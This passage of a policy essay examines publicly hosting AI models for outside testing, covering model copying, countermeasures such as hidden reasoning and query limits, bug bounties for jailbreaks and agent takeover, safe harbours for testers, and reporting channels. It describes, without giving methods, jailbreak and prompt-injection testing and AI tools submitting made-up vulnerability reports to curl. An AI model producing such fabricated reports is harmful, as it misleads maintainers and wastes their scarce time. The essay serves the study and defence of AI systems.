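The American telecommunications agency NTIA used a similar test when it considered whether developers should release their models' weights. NTIA's *Public Safety* examines how much risk open weights add beyond that from closed models, search engines and other tools people can already use. It also notes that a company can screen what users send through an interface. The same is true of a hosted version.

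Public hosting adds little risk for a chatbot already on sale. If the chatbot answers a million queries a day and the hosted version accepts another 10,000, the total rises by 1%. Anyone with a credit card could already have sent those queries, and Chinese companies that the developer had refused to sell to evidently could have too.

The terms of the duty could still make copying easier. Free, unlimited access would remove the cost of copying a model, and a rule against turning anyone away would prevent a developer from blocking a competitor it had caught copying. A law could avoid most of these problems by counting a model sold on ordinary commercial terms as hosted, provided that its terms of service allow testing.

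The fraud model is nearly the opposite case. At present a claimant submits one real claim and receives one decision, perhaps weeks later. With a hosted version that accepts ten queries a day, she could test 300 variations of a claim in a month. The city would be creating this opportunity, and the people best placed to exploit it are those the model is supposed to catch. Hosting a model that had been withheld as too dangerous would raise the same problem with far more at stake.

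The hospital's model is somewhere between these. Patients have little reason to fool a system that is checking them for cancer, although Finlayson and colleagues (2019) warned in *Science* that doctors or companies might alter medical data to get paid by insurers. The vendor would mainly worry about copying. A competitor could upload thousands of scans and use the model's answers as free labels to train its own model, which would hurt the vendor but probably not the patients.

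Each case requires weighing the gain to attackers against the gain to honest people. Claimants who lose benefits because of a biased model may be unable to prove it without some form of testing. If outsiders find one flaw that has wrongly stopped payments to 2,000 families, the city may reasonably decide that finding it outweighs some additional fraud. A similar benefit could not justify making it easier to get advice on chemical weapons from a chatbot, because a single success might kill many people.

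### What the countermeasures cost honest testers

Operators can make copying and practice harder, but nearly every method of doing so also hampers testing.

A limit on queries is the most obvious defence. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 queries without a failure rule out only flaws more common than about three in a hundred, but 300 people with 100 queries each could together rule out anything more common than one in 10,000, so a limit restricts a crowd less than a lone researcher. But copiers can also divide their work. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 700 exchanges each, while the 50 busiest people in the later Gray Swan contest made nearly 4,800 attempts each. A limit low enough to stop the average copying account would have stopped the most active testers long before they finished. For the simple fraud model with 20 inputs, no limit that allowed useful testing could be low enough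 to prevent copying.

The total number of queries is also a poor guide to who is copying. Participants in Anthropic's public demo held over 300,000 chats, about twice as many as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it recognises copiers by repetitive prompts concentrated on a few valuable abilities, but a researcher who submits a thousand pairs of nearly identical claims also produces repetitive queries.

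Coarser answers slow people down but don't stop them. If the fraud model shows only "flagged" or "not flagged", a tester can take one claim of each kind and try a claim halfway between them. Repeating this ten times locates the cut-off to within about a thousandth of the original distance. If the model has 20 inputs that vary smoothly, as incomes do, finding 20 such points takes about 200 queries and is enough to predict its decisions. An honest tester needs the extra queries too, and can easily miss a small bias. Rounding scores to the nearest five would be a fair compromise for a model that is hard to copy, but it would do little to protect a very simple one.

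Developers of language models now hide much of the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that reasoning is especially useful for training copies. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the financial journalist 许 reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a copy trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of programming tasks, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. How much protection the summaries provide depends on what the copy would have scored without any training on Claude's answers.

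OpenAI has made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. In one internal test, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). O'Shei, a software developer, objects that visible reasoning often gives the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. Public testers would also lose this warning if the reasoning were hidden.

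Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the reasoning that followed. It acknowledges that such changes have legitimate uses. A tester who suspects that one remark made the model behave badly may want to change only that remark and run the rest again. The benefit of the restriction appears substantial. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that copiers obtain around 90 to 99 percent less data, though it calls the evidence early.

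Blocking suspicious requests can block honest people by mistake. Anthropic's filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, according to 许. At one in a thousand, a public test of 300,000 queries would lose 300. The true number might be higher because testers deliberately send odd requests. Anthropic now charges for blocked requests, which a hosted version should at least not do.

Secretly changed answers are worse for testers than blocked requests, because a tester can see a block and complain about it. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, and Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that can make the copies perform worse. A tester mistaken for a copier would then report flaws that do not exist or miss real ones, and would have no reliable way of knowing. A hosting law should therefore allow operators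 to refuse queries openly but forbid them to falsify the answers.

Registration with proof of identity makes query limits more effective, because people can't get around them by opening new accounts. But registration also discourages the people whose unusual queries a public test is meant to attract. A claimant may not want the welfare agency to know that she has been examining its fraud model. The agency might be tempted to compare real claims with the test queries and investigate any that match. This would catch some cheats who had rehearsed, but also honest people who had entered their own details to see whether the model would flag them. An independent body could hold the names and release them only when there was evidence of abuse.

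Stricter checks also affect researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups after finding that fraudsters exploited those routes most often.

Companies want to hear about some of these weaknesses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws and found that they accepted reports about model extraction more consistently (90%) than reports about jailbreaks (27%). Vendors may therefore welcome a tester who discovers that a hosted version leaks its weights, provided that she passes the checks required for access.

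A watermark interferes with testing much less. The model slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, which a reader will not normally notice. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that another model trained on such text picks up a detectable trace, even when as little as 5% of its training text carries the watermark. The trace may help to prove copying afterwards, but it does not prevent copying, and a foreign court may disregard it. The method does not work for a fraud model that returns only a decision. The city would instead have to plant a few wrong decisions, and an honest tester might report one as a flaw.

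The drawbacks of delaying public hosting vary more from case to case. A developer could host each language model six months after its release, when it would be less useful to copiers who want the latest abilities, as MiniMax evidently did. But flaws would then affect people for six months before outside testers could find them, and some would no longer exist in the deployed system. Delay would do very little to protect the fraud model unless the city changed its signals of fraud in the meantime. The more an old version resembles the current one, the more useful it is both for testing and for attackers' practice.

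## Paying and protecting security researchers

A tester who discovers that the city's fraud model penalises people paid in cash can report the flaw to the city, publish it, sell it or keep quiet. The argument for public hosting relies on testers usually reporting what they find. Whether they do depends on the reward, the effort and the risk that the operator will sue or ban them for testing.

### How a bounty works

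A bounty may cover only some kinds of flaws. In May 2026, Anthropic's security bounty covered the company's infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or false statements by its models. People who found those could report them by email.

Google publishes a table of the maximum reward for each type of flaw, with tiers based on how important the affected system is. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), reviewers then set the actual amount, raising it for a good report and lowering it if the flaw is hard to exploit. They also rate the severity of the attack. A welfare agency could base its severity levels on how many people a flaw affects and how much money they lose.

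Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. If *p* is the chance of finding a flaw, *d* the chance that somebody else has already reported it, and *R* the reward, a tester can expect to earn

*p* × (1 − *d*) × *R*.

Suppose a week's work gives a researcher a 10% chance of finding a flaw worth $5,000, but 30% of such flaws turn out to be duplicates, which earn her nothing. She can expect $350 for the week. If duplicates rise to 60%, she can expect $200.

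Anthropic also pays only once for several flaws with the same cause. Engineers can usually tell whether one repair will fix two flaws in ordinary software, but this is harder with a neural network. If one tester reports that the fraud model penalises cash payments and another that it penalises irregular wages, the city may not know whether these are the same flaw until it has retrained the model. An operator that has sole say over which reports are duplicates also has a financial incentive to reject reports as duplicates.

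Bounties normally require secrecy until the company has dealt with the flaw. Anthropic asks testers to tell nobody until it gives written permission, and sets itself no deadline for giving it. It is stricter with other companies when its staff find flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time before the company publishes such flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. This is equally true of flaws in Anthropic's own products, so testers should expect more duplicate reports.

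### Whether higher rewards bring better reports

In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for the least important ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after. They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid.

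| | Flaws per month before | Flaws per month after | Change in number | Change in average reward | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

Flaws in the most important systems increased most, from about one every three months to about three a month, with an elasticity of 7.2. This elasticity is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32) because there were few of these flaws to begin with.

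The extra flaws were expensive, at roughly $11,500 each. Google's monthly bill, calculated by multiplying the number of flaws by the average reward, rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. Most of the extra money went on flaws that people would probably have reported at the old rates.

The higher rewards may not have caused the increase. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and found one for the most important systems, but no clear one for flaws in general. The overall increase disappeared when they left out Google's cloud products, which got a separate bounty that October, although the increase in the best reports remained. The average payment rose by 76% in two other Google bounties whose reward tables had not changed, so average payments can change a lot for other reasons. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how many of the flaws Google's own engineers would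 have found.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and existing participants found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participants. Professionals live partly on bounties and go where the pay is best. Incidental finders, who are the majority, come across a flaw while using a product. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more has little effect.

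Claimants who notice something odd about the fraud model are incidental finders, so the city should offer them a short form and a modest fixed payment. A developer that wants someone to spend weeks attacking a powerful model needs professionals, and should concentrate its money on the most serious flaws. It can't always outbid exploit brokers, who buy flaws for use in attacks and offer far more than bounties do, though only for a few kinds of flaw.

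### What AI companies accept

Of the 264 AI vendors studied by Piao and colleagues, 36% gave outsiders no public channel for reporting flaws. Another 40% ran a bounty program, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Model providers did best, with only 8% lacking a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. The vendor of a hospital's diagnostic model or a city's fraud model may be more like the platform companies.

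The percentages for particular flaws rest on very few policies, because most vendors never mention them:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted, out of policies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 of 9 |
| Model extraction | 9 of 10 |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 of 11 |
| False outputs ("hallucinations") | 1 of 7 |

These figures do not show that the other vendors reject such reports. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, for example, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI. But testers cannot know in advance whether they will be paid for finding a kind of flaw that the policy doesn't mention, which is a reason not to look for it.

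Companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and false outputs. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks entirely may be infeasible. OpenAI said that such problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta said that some cannot be reproduced consistently. Google's first argument is reasonable when a user tricks a model into swearing, but it does not apply when a model helps someone make a weapon, because the victims are other people.

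The exclusions cover much of what goes wrong in practice. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported AI incidents involving these vendors, but only about 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because journalists are more likely to report on a racist chatbot than a leaked password. Even so, a typical security bounty would not pay a claimant for showing that a fraud model discriminates against her. There are exceptions, such as the travel company Skyscanner, which gives testers an example query for finding bias in its AI.

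### Flaws kept for invited testers

Since that study, companies have accepted more kinds of reports from the public but left the search for the most dangerous jailbreaks to testers they choose. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that its security bounty did not cover (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks but pays for reports of attacks that take over a user's AI agent, agents that do other plausible and material harm, and outputs that reveal proprietary information about the models' reasoning.

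An attack that takes over an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This spares OpenAI from checking flukes, but it excludes some serious flaws. An attack that works one time in ten would still take over about 100 agents if someone sent it to 1,000. Chance can also make an honest tester's valid attack appear to fall short. If an attack works half the time, ten tries will produce fewer than five successes in 38% of cases.

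OpenAI pays for biological jailbreaks through a separate private programme. In July 2026, it doubled the programme's reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. It gives the testers it accepts free access to a model with the latest safeguards. Testers may not reveal any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. An earlier Anthropic programme, which tested safeguards before release, offered up to $15,000. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes its successor, which offered up to $25,000.

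Google launched a bounty for AI flaws in 2025. Piao and colleagues report that Google also has a dedicated channel for abuse risks, which it regards as "often inherent to product features".

Cost is probably one reason public bounties exclude jailbreaks. In the later Gray Swan contest, testers made 8,648 successful attacks, many of them probably variations on a few tricks. Paying $500 for each attack would have cost more than $4 million, a hundred times the contest's prize money. Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids this expense, because a reworded trick counts as the same discovery.

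Testing for biological jailbreaks also carries a danger that testing for most software flaws does not, because the tester has to ask for harmful information and gets it if she succeeds. A public contest would produce thousands of such requests, which would make a real attacker's hard to notice. Jailbreaks also often work on several companies' models, so publishing one that only one company has fixed could help someone attack the others. These are good reasons to select the testers and keep the methods secret.

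Companies have weaker reasons to keep test results secret than to keep the methods secret. A $50,000 reward that hundreds of experienced testers have failed to win would be fairly good evidence that the safeguards are strong, but the public cannot judge that evidence without knowing how many people tried. Companies could publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the number of rewards paid without revealing any method, as Anthropic did for its two tests in 2025.

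### The legal risks of testing

Someone who tests an AI system without permission may face criminal charges, a lawsuit or the loss of their account. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, warning that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Testing whether a model gives worse advice to women, for example, may not count as security research. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

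A company's terms of service are a more common obstacle. They often forbid users to bypass safeguards or send automated queries, and the company can close the account of a user who breaks them without going to court. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that this deters the researchers with the fewest connections. Much of the published research comes from groups with direct links to the companies they study. Thousands of other researchers may be unwilling to risk a ban, especially if they need the same account for other work.

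Copyright law seemed to pose another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. One already covered security research, but its supporters doubted that it extended to bias. Jonathan Weiss therefore petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and a group of academics backed him and asked for a broader exemption that would also cover other harmful outputs.

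Groups representing copyright owners objected that the exemption's wording might cover Blu-ray players that contain AI, and that the researchers' real problem was the terms of service. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, agreed about the terms of service. She called the research socially important but recommended refusing the exemption. A banned researcher who opens a new account still logs in with a valid password, which most courts do not regard as bypassing a technical measure, and a researcher who slows down her queries to stay within a limit is obeying it. Perlmutter concluded that the companies' control of their own platforms blocked the research, and that no copyright exemption could change that.

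The telecommunications agency NTIA had favoured an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, followed Perlmutter's advice in full. NTIA notes that the next opportunity for an exemption will come in 2027 at the earliest.

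The refusal was partly good news for testers, because the government's copyright experts had concluded that ordinary AI testing probably does not break section 1201, although a court could disagree. They also said that a useful law would have to address the terms of service and the bans.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour. Longpre and others warned in a paper that month that a promise not to sue is not enough on its own. The U.S. Copyright Office quoted their observation that legal safe harbours "do not prevent account suspensions". Longpre and others also noted that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's models because anyone could download them, so nobody could lose an account for testing them.

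The following year, a larger group that included people from Google, Microsoft and several bounty platforms made broader proposals. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for bounties that cover many kinds of flaw, combined with legal safe harbours. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) describes a safe harbour in which a company publishes rules for testers and promises not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke them. Testers could also submit reports anonymously.

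The requirement for evidence is the most valuable part. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over its security bounty if a tester acts in good faith "in our sole determination", and says it will generally presume good faith from those who follow its rules. But a tester who has embarrassed a company will not want that company to be the only judge of her motives. The promise also does not cover account bans.

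Some companies have made stronger commitments. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. In 2026 HackerOne introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies can adopt and advertise on their HackerOne profiles. According to CyberScoop, a company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action over authorised research and to support testers if anyone else sues them. The promise of support would help someone who tests a hospital's chatbot with the hospital's permission and is then sued by the vendor.

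Voluntary promises have a poor record in this area. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Nearly a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that few had done so, and said several had indicated they would not change their policies until the government made them. This is some of the most direct evidence that compulsion works where voluntary action fails, although it comes from campaigners describing private conversations.

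A defence law for 2024 ordered the Pentagon to create a bounty for security flaws in the large AI models it uses. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to extend the bounty to unsafe behaviour, and to extend a proposed safe harbour for researchers who study social media to those who study AI platforms. They claimed that testing adds no danger because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This argument, like the Swiss Chancellery's similar one, does not apply to a withheld model.

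### Hosting without legal protection

A duty to host would remove some of the legal risk by itself. If the law requires a city to let the public query its fraud model, a person who does so can hardly be accessing the computer without permission. And if the hosted version needs no account, researchers don't risk having one suspended.

However, the city could undo much of this through its terms of use. It might forbid automated queries, deliberate attempts to make the model fail, or publication of the results. People would still notice some flaws, as Twitter's users did, and a few determined experts would get around the terms, as Lewis and her co-authors did in Switzerland. But the city would lose the patient researcher who submits a thousand pairs of claims, because her testing most obviously breaks the rules. She may also work for a university whose lawyers will read the terms before she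 starts.

There is no good measure of how many flaws go unreported for this reason. Longpre and Appel write that many researchers do not report flaws, and blame the lack of legal protection and of any system for passing on reports, but they give no number. People have made millions of attempts in public contests, which shows that they test eagerly when they have permission. But the contests also offered prizes and a friendly organiser, so they don't show how much permission alone contributed.

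A hosting law should therefore override any term that forbids good-faith testing of the hosted version, and should require evidence of harm or abuse before an operator can sue or ban a tester. It should bind the vendor as well as the agency or hospital that uses the model. The law can also limit lawsuits over early publication, as Switzerland's rules do. Operators would still need to be able to block people who copy a model while pretending to test it. An appeal to an independent body would protect researchers mistaken for copiers.

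Operators can offer legal protection without offering a bounty. It costs them almost nothing, and it helps people who find flaws by chance, whom larger rewards do not attract.

### Who takes part, and for how much

Bounties can look like a way to get skilled work cheaply. Wang and colleagues compare them to the gig economy, in which people do individual jobs without a salary. In the Google data, 487 people found 957 flaws over two years and earned an average of about $4,500 each, excluding grants and special events. This average omits everyone who found nothing, including the vast majority of newcomers. Participants chose to take part, and some earned far more than the average, but they carried nearly all the risk of failure.

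A long and varied search that finds nothing is also useful to a company, even though the company doesn't pay for it, because it suggests that flaws of that kind are rare. The company could pay a small amount for such a search if it is well documented. It could confirm from its own records that the tester sent the queries, but it would also have to check that they were not thousands of versions of the same one.

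The complaint that bounties draw on a narrow group is partly right. Google paid 632 people from 68 countries in 2023, so the group is not narrow geographically. But Anthropic's security bounty excludes residents of countries under American sanctions, and the biological programmes select applicants, with OpenAI choosing partly on experience. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that vetted security professionals may also use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer safeguards.

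Selecting experienced security researchers makes sense for testing whether a safeguard can be defeated, but it works badly for finding flaws that depend on knowing what it is like to live on irregular wages or read medical advice in a second language. Raising the top reward will not attract people who know this, since most of them do not think of themselves as security researchers and have never heard of HackerOne. A city that wants to hear from welfare claimants would probably learn more by paying a welfare advice centre for a few days of testing than by offering $50,000 to anyone who breaks the model.

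## The reporting page: from report to repair

A claimant who proves that the city's fraud model penalises cash payments achieves little until somebody changes the model. Several governments already require a public channel for reporting flaws, though mostly flaws in computer security.

### Laws that require a channel

In September 2020 CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to tell the public how to report weaknesses in their systems. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* gave each agency 180 days to publish a policy on its website, and two years to extend it to every system reachable over the internet. Under the policy, the agency must let anyone test the covered systems, accept anonymous reports and promise not to take legal action against people who try in good faith to follow the policy. An agency may ask a finder to delay publication for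 a reasonable time, and CISA's guidance suggests that more than 90 days is hard to justify.

The directive sets no deadline for repairs. Agencies choose their own target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports, and send figures to CISA every quarter, including the number of valid reports still open after 90 days.

In 2023 agencies sorted through more than 7,000 submissions to the government's reporting platform, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2024). They judged 15% valid, or about 1,050, and repaired 872 vulnerabilities, 78% more than the year before. That is roughly five repairs for every six valid reports, though the true rate may be lower because some of the repairs probably dealt with reports from 2022. This is still fairly good evidence that reports about ordinary software lead to repairs, even without a deadline.

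The directive would help the claimant less. It covers weaknesses that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger, but a model can treat cash-paid workers unfairly without anyone attacking it. An agency also needs the vendor's consent to open a vendor's system to testers, so a hospital under the same rule might have to leave out its diagnostic model.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI, points out that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. The Act, adopted in 2024, also requires them to provide a contact address and to repair vulnerabilities "without delay". Most of its duties apply from December 2027. It too is about security, so a biased but secure model would satisfy it.

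China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, come closest to the proposal's reporting page. Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient portal for public complaints, publish how they handle complaints and how quickly, and tell people the outcome. Under article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. A draft had given providers three months to retrain, but the final text dropped the deadline. Illegal content in China includes political speech, so the portal collects reports of forbidden opinions as well as dangerous medical advice. There seem to be no published figures on how often complaints lead to repairs.

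### One report's path through a form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and keepers of incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and identified five problems:

- People cannot find the right channel. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had one.
- Each system accepts different flaws and sorts them into different categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for instance, but its bounty covers only three.
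- Forms range from 7 fields to 53, and many leave out details that developers need for a repair.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on. There is little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- Few forms warn about evidence that is illegal to possess. A tester who attaches an image of child sexual abuse to prove that a model can produce one may be committing a crime.

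In response, they built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several recipients. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's chatbot in Portuguese how much fever medicine to give a toddler, and it recommends an adult dose. Two other companies' chatbots make the same mistake. The form starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She answers no to all three, so the form skips its questions about attackers. Had she answered yes to the last one, the form would have directed her to the proper authorities and ended there.

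She then describes the flaw. The form has as many as 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. Developers would like to know which model and version she used, how she reached it and where she was, because a product such as Claude comes in many versions and runs inside other companies' products. She does not know the version, so she can choose "unknown", an option that people who tried early prototypes had asked for. The form shows her policies that the answer may violate and suggests recipients based on what she has entered. She can download the report and send it herself, or have the form send it to all three developers and an incident database in a format their software can read. By default, the form's server keeps no copy, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

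The reporting page may not list the hospital as a recipient, because the hospital is a developer's customer. If the hospital's own instructions to the chatbot caused the mistake, the developers can do little about it. The hospital therefore also needs its own reporting page and a way to forward reports to its vendor.

Security researchers tried the prototypes on real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to clearer wording. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI produces more reports or faster repairs. The study is good evidence of why reports go astray, but much weaker evidence that a better form gets flaws repaired.

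Among the experts, people who report flaws wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. Asking only relevant questions helps both. A hosted version could help more, because its software already has the version number, the settings, the exact input and the answer. A button beside each answer could attach all of these, leaving the nurse to explain only why the dose is wrong. It should send nothing until she agrees, in case she has entered a real patient's details. For decisions that arrive by post, a reference number on the letter could serve the same purpose.

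### From false reports to too many good ones

The best-documented case of an overloaded reporting channel is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations. A security team of seven handled its reports in 2025. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that the bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026, paid out more than $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15% of reports were valid in earlier years, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, largely because people were sending in whatever an AI model told them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, debunks one such report, in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened.

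If an operator receives 1,000 reports, 5% of them valid, and takes an hour to check each one, it spends 20 hours for every valid report. At 15% it spends less than seven. An hour is optimistic for curl, where three or four people each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours per valid one at the 2025 rate of 5%. Some members of the team might have had only three hours a week for the project. Long, plausible reports that turned out to be wrong did the most harm, since the team could dismiss obvious nonsense in minutes.

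Stenberg hoped that people would stop inventing flaws if there was no money in it. At first fewer reports arrived, although curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to another site, which may have put people off. The move proved inconvenient, and curl went back to HackerOne in March without restoring the rewards. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but they were much better. In April, 15 to 16% were valid, and nearly all were written with the help of AI (*High-Quality Chaos*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). By May, more than one report was arriving every day, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours (*The pressure*, daniel.haxx.se). In October, Stenberg rejected advice to disregard AI-assisted reports, because most were accurate and some described real vulnerabilities (*ignore the slop*, 2026).

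The end of the bounty probably explains only part of this improvement. The AI tools were getting better over the same months, and maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend.

Better reports can create more work than bad ones. If *N* is the number of reports, *t* the hours needed to check one, *v* the valid share and *r* the hours needed for a repair, the total is

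*N* × (*t* + *v* × *r*).

If checking a report takes one hour and repairing a valid flaw takes five, 1,000 reports, 5% of them valid, take 1,250 hours. If the operator receives 2,000 reports and 15% are valid, the work takes 3,500 hours. The hours spent per valid report fall from 25 to about 12, but the operator needs nearly three times the staff.

This shortage of people to make repairs led HackerOne to pause the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid rewards for flaws found in curl and other open-source software. The fund gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project that made the repair. When it closed the fund to new reports from 27 March 2026, HackerOne wrote that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". Node.js, a popular system for running web software, depended on the fund for its rewards and had to stop paying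 them (Node.js, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

Projects that invite reports will not necessarily be flooded with false ones, as curl was in 2025. HackerOne's figures for that period showed that report volumes were roughly flat or falling at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails. HackerOne (2026) says that submissions across its whole platform rose 76% in a year, while the share confirmed as exploitable held steady at about 25%. The company published these numbers to advertise a service for checking reports, so it had a reason to stress the volume but less reason to overstate the quality.

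### Ways to filter reports

People often urged curl to charge a deposit and refund it for valid reports. Suppose the deposit is $20 and the reward $500. Someone who sends in AI-generated guesses, 5% of which are right, can expect to win $25 and lose $19 per report, so he still makes a profit. A claimant who wants no reward and is 60% sure that the agency will accept her report can expect to lose $8, so the deposit would deter her. Stenberg objected on more practical grounds that international payments and refunds are a lot of work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

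Filtering by reputation has a similar drawback. In early 2026, after receiving more than 30 reports in about a month, Node.js began to require a minimum score based on a person's record on HackerOne. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) adds that since 19 February, newcomers without a score cannot report through HackerOne and must contact the security staff on a chat service. This may suit a project whose useful reports come mainly from specialists, but a nurse reporting the only flaw she will ever find has no score, and neither does anyone who reports anonymously. An operator could reasonably use scores to decide which reports to read first, as long as it reads the others too.

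Requiring a way to reproduce the flaw is fairer, because it tests the report and not the person. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a way to reproduce it, from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an automated service that searches open-source code. Stenberg (2026) records in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it described. Requiring reproduction evidently removes most invented problems, since 41 of the 45 were real, but it does not show which real ones matter. Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. About two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unrepaired.

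An operator that hosts a version of the system can automatically check a tester's report by rerunning the same inputs on that version, several times if the answers vary. This will usually expose a made-up conversation immediately. If the report is about a drug dose, a pharmacist must still decide whether the dose was dangerous.

Automated triage goes further by letting a model judge whether reports are valid. Suppose a filter discards 90% of invalid reports and, by mistake, 10% of valid ones. Of 1,000 reports with 50 valid, it would let through 140, including 45 valid ones. The operator would spend about three hours per valid report instead of 20, but lose five valid reports. Whether the time saved justifies that loss depends on which five are lost. In his October slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context, and a filter trained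 on past security reports may be worst at recognising the unusual complaints that public testing is meant to attract. The operator should tell people when a machine has rejected their report and let them request a human review.

Duplicate reports are mostly a nuisance to curl's maintainers, but they give a welfare agency some idea of how common a flaw is. If fifty claimants make the same complaint, software can group their reports so that staff investigate once, as long as it records how many there were.

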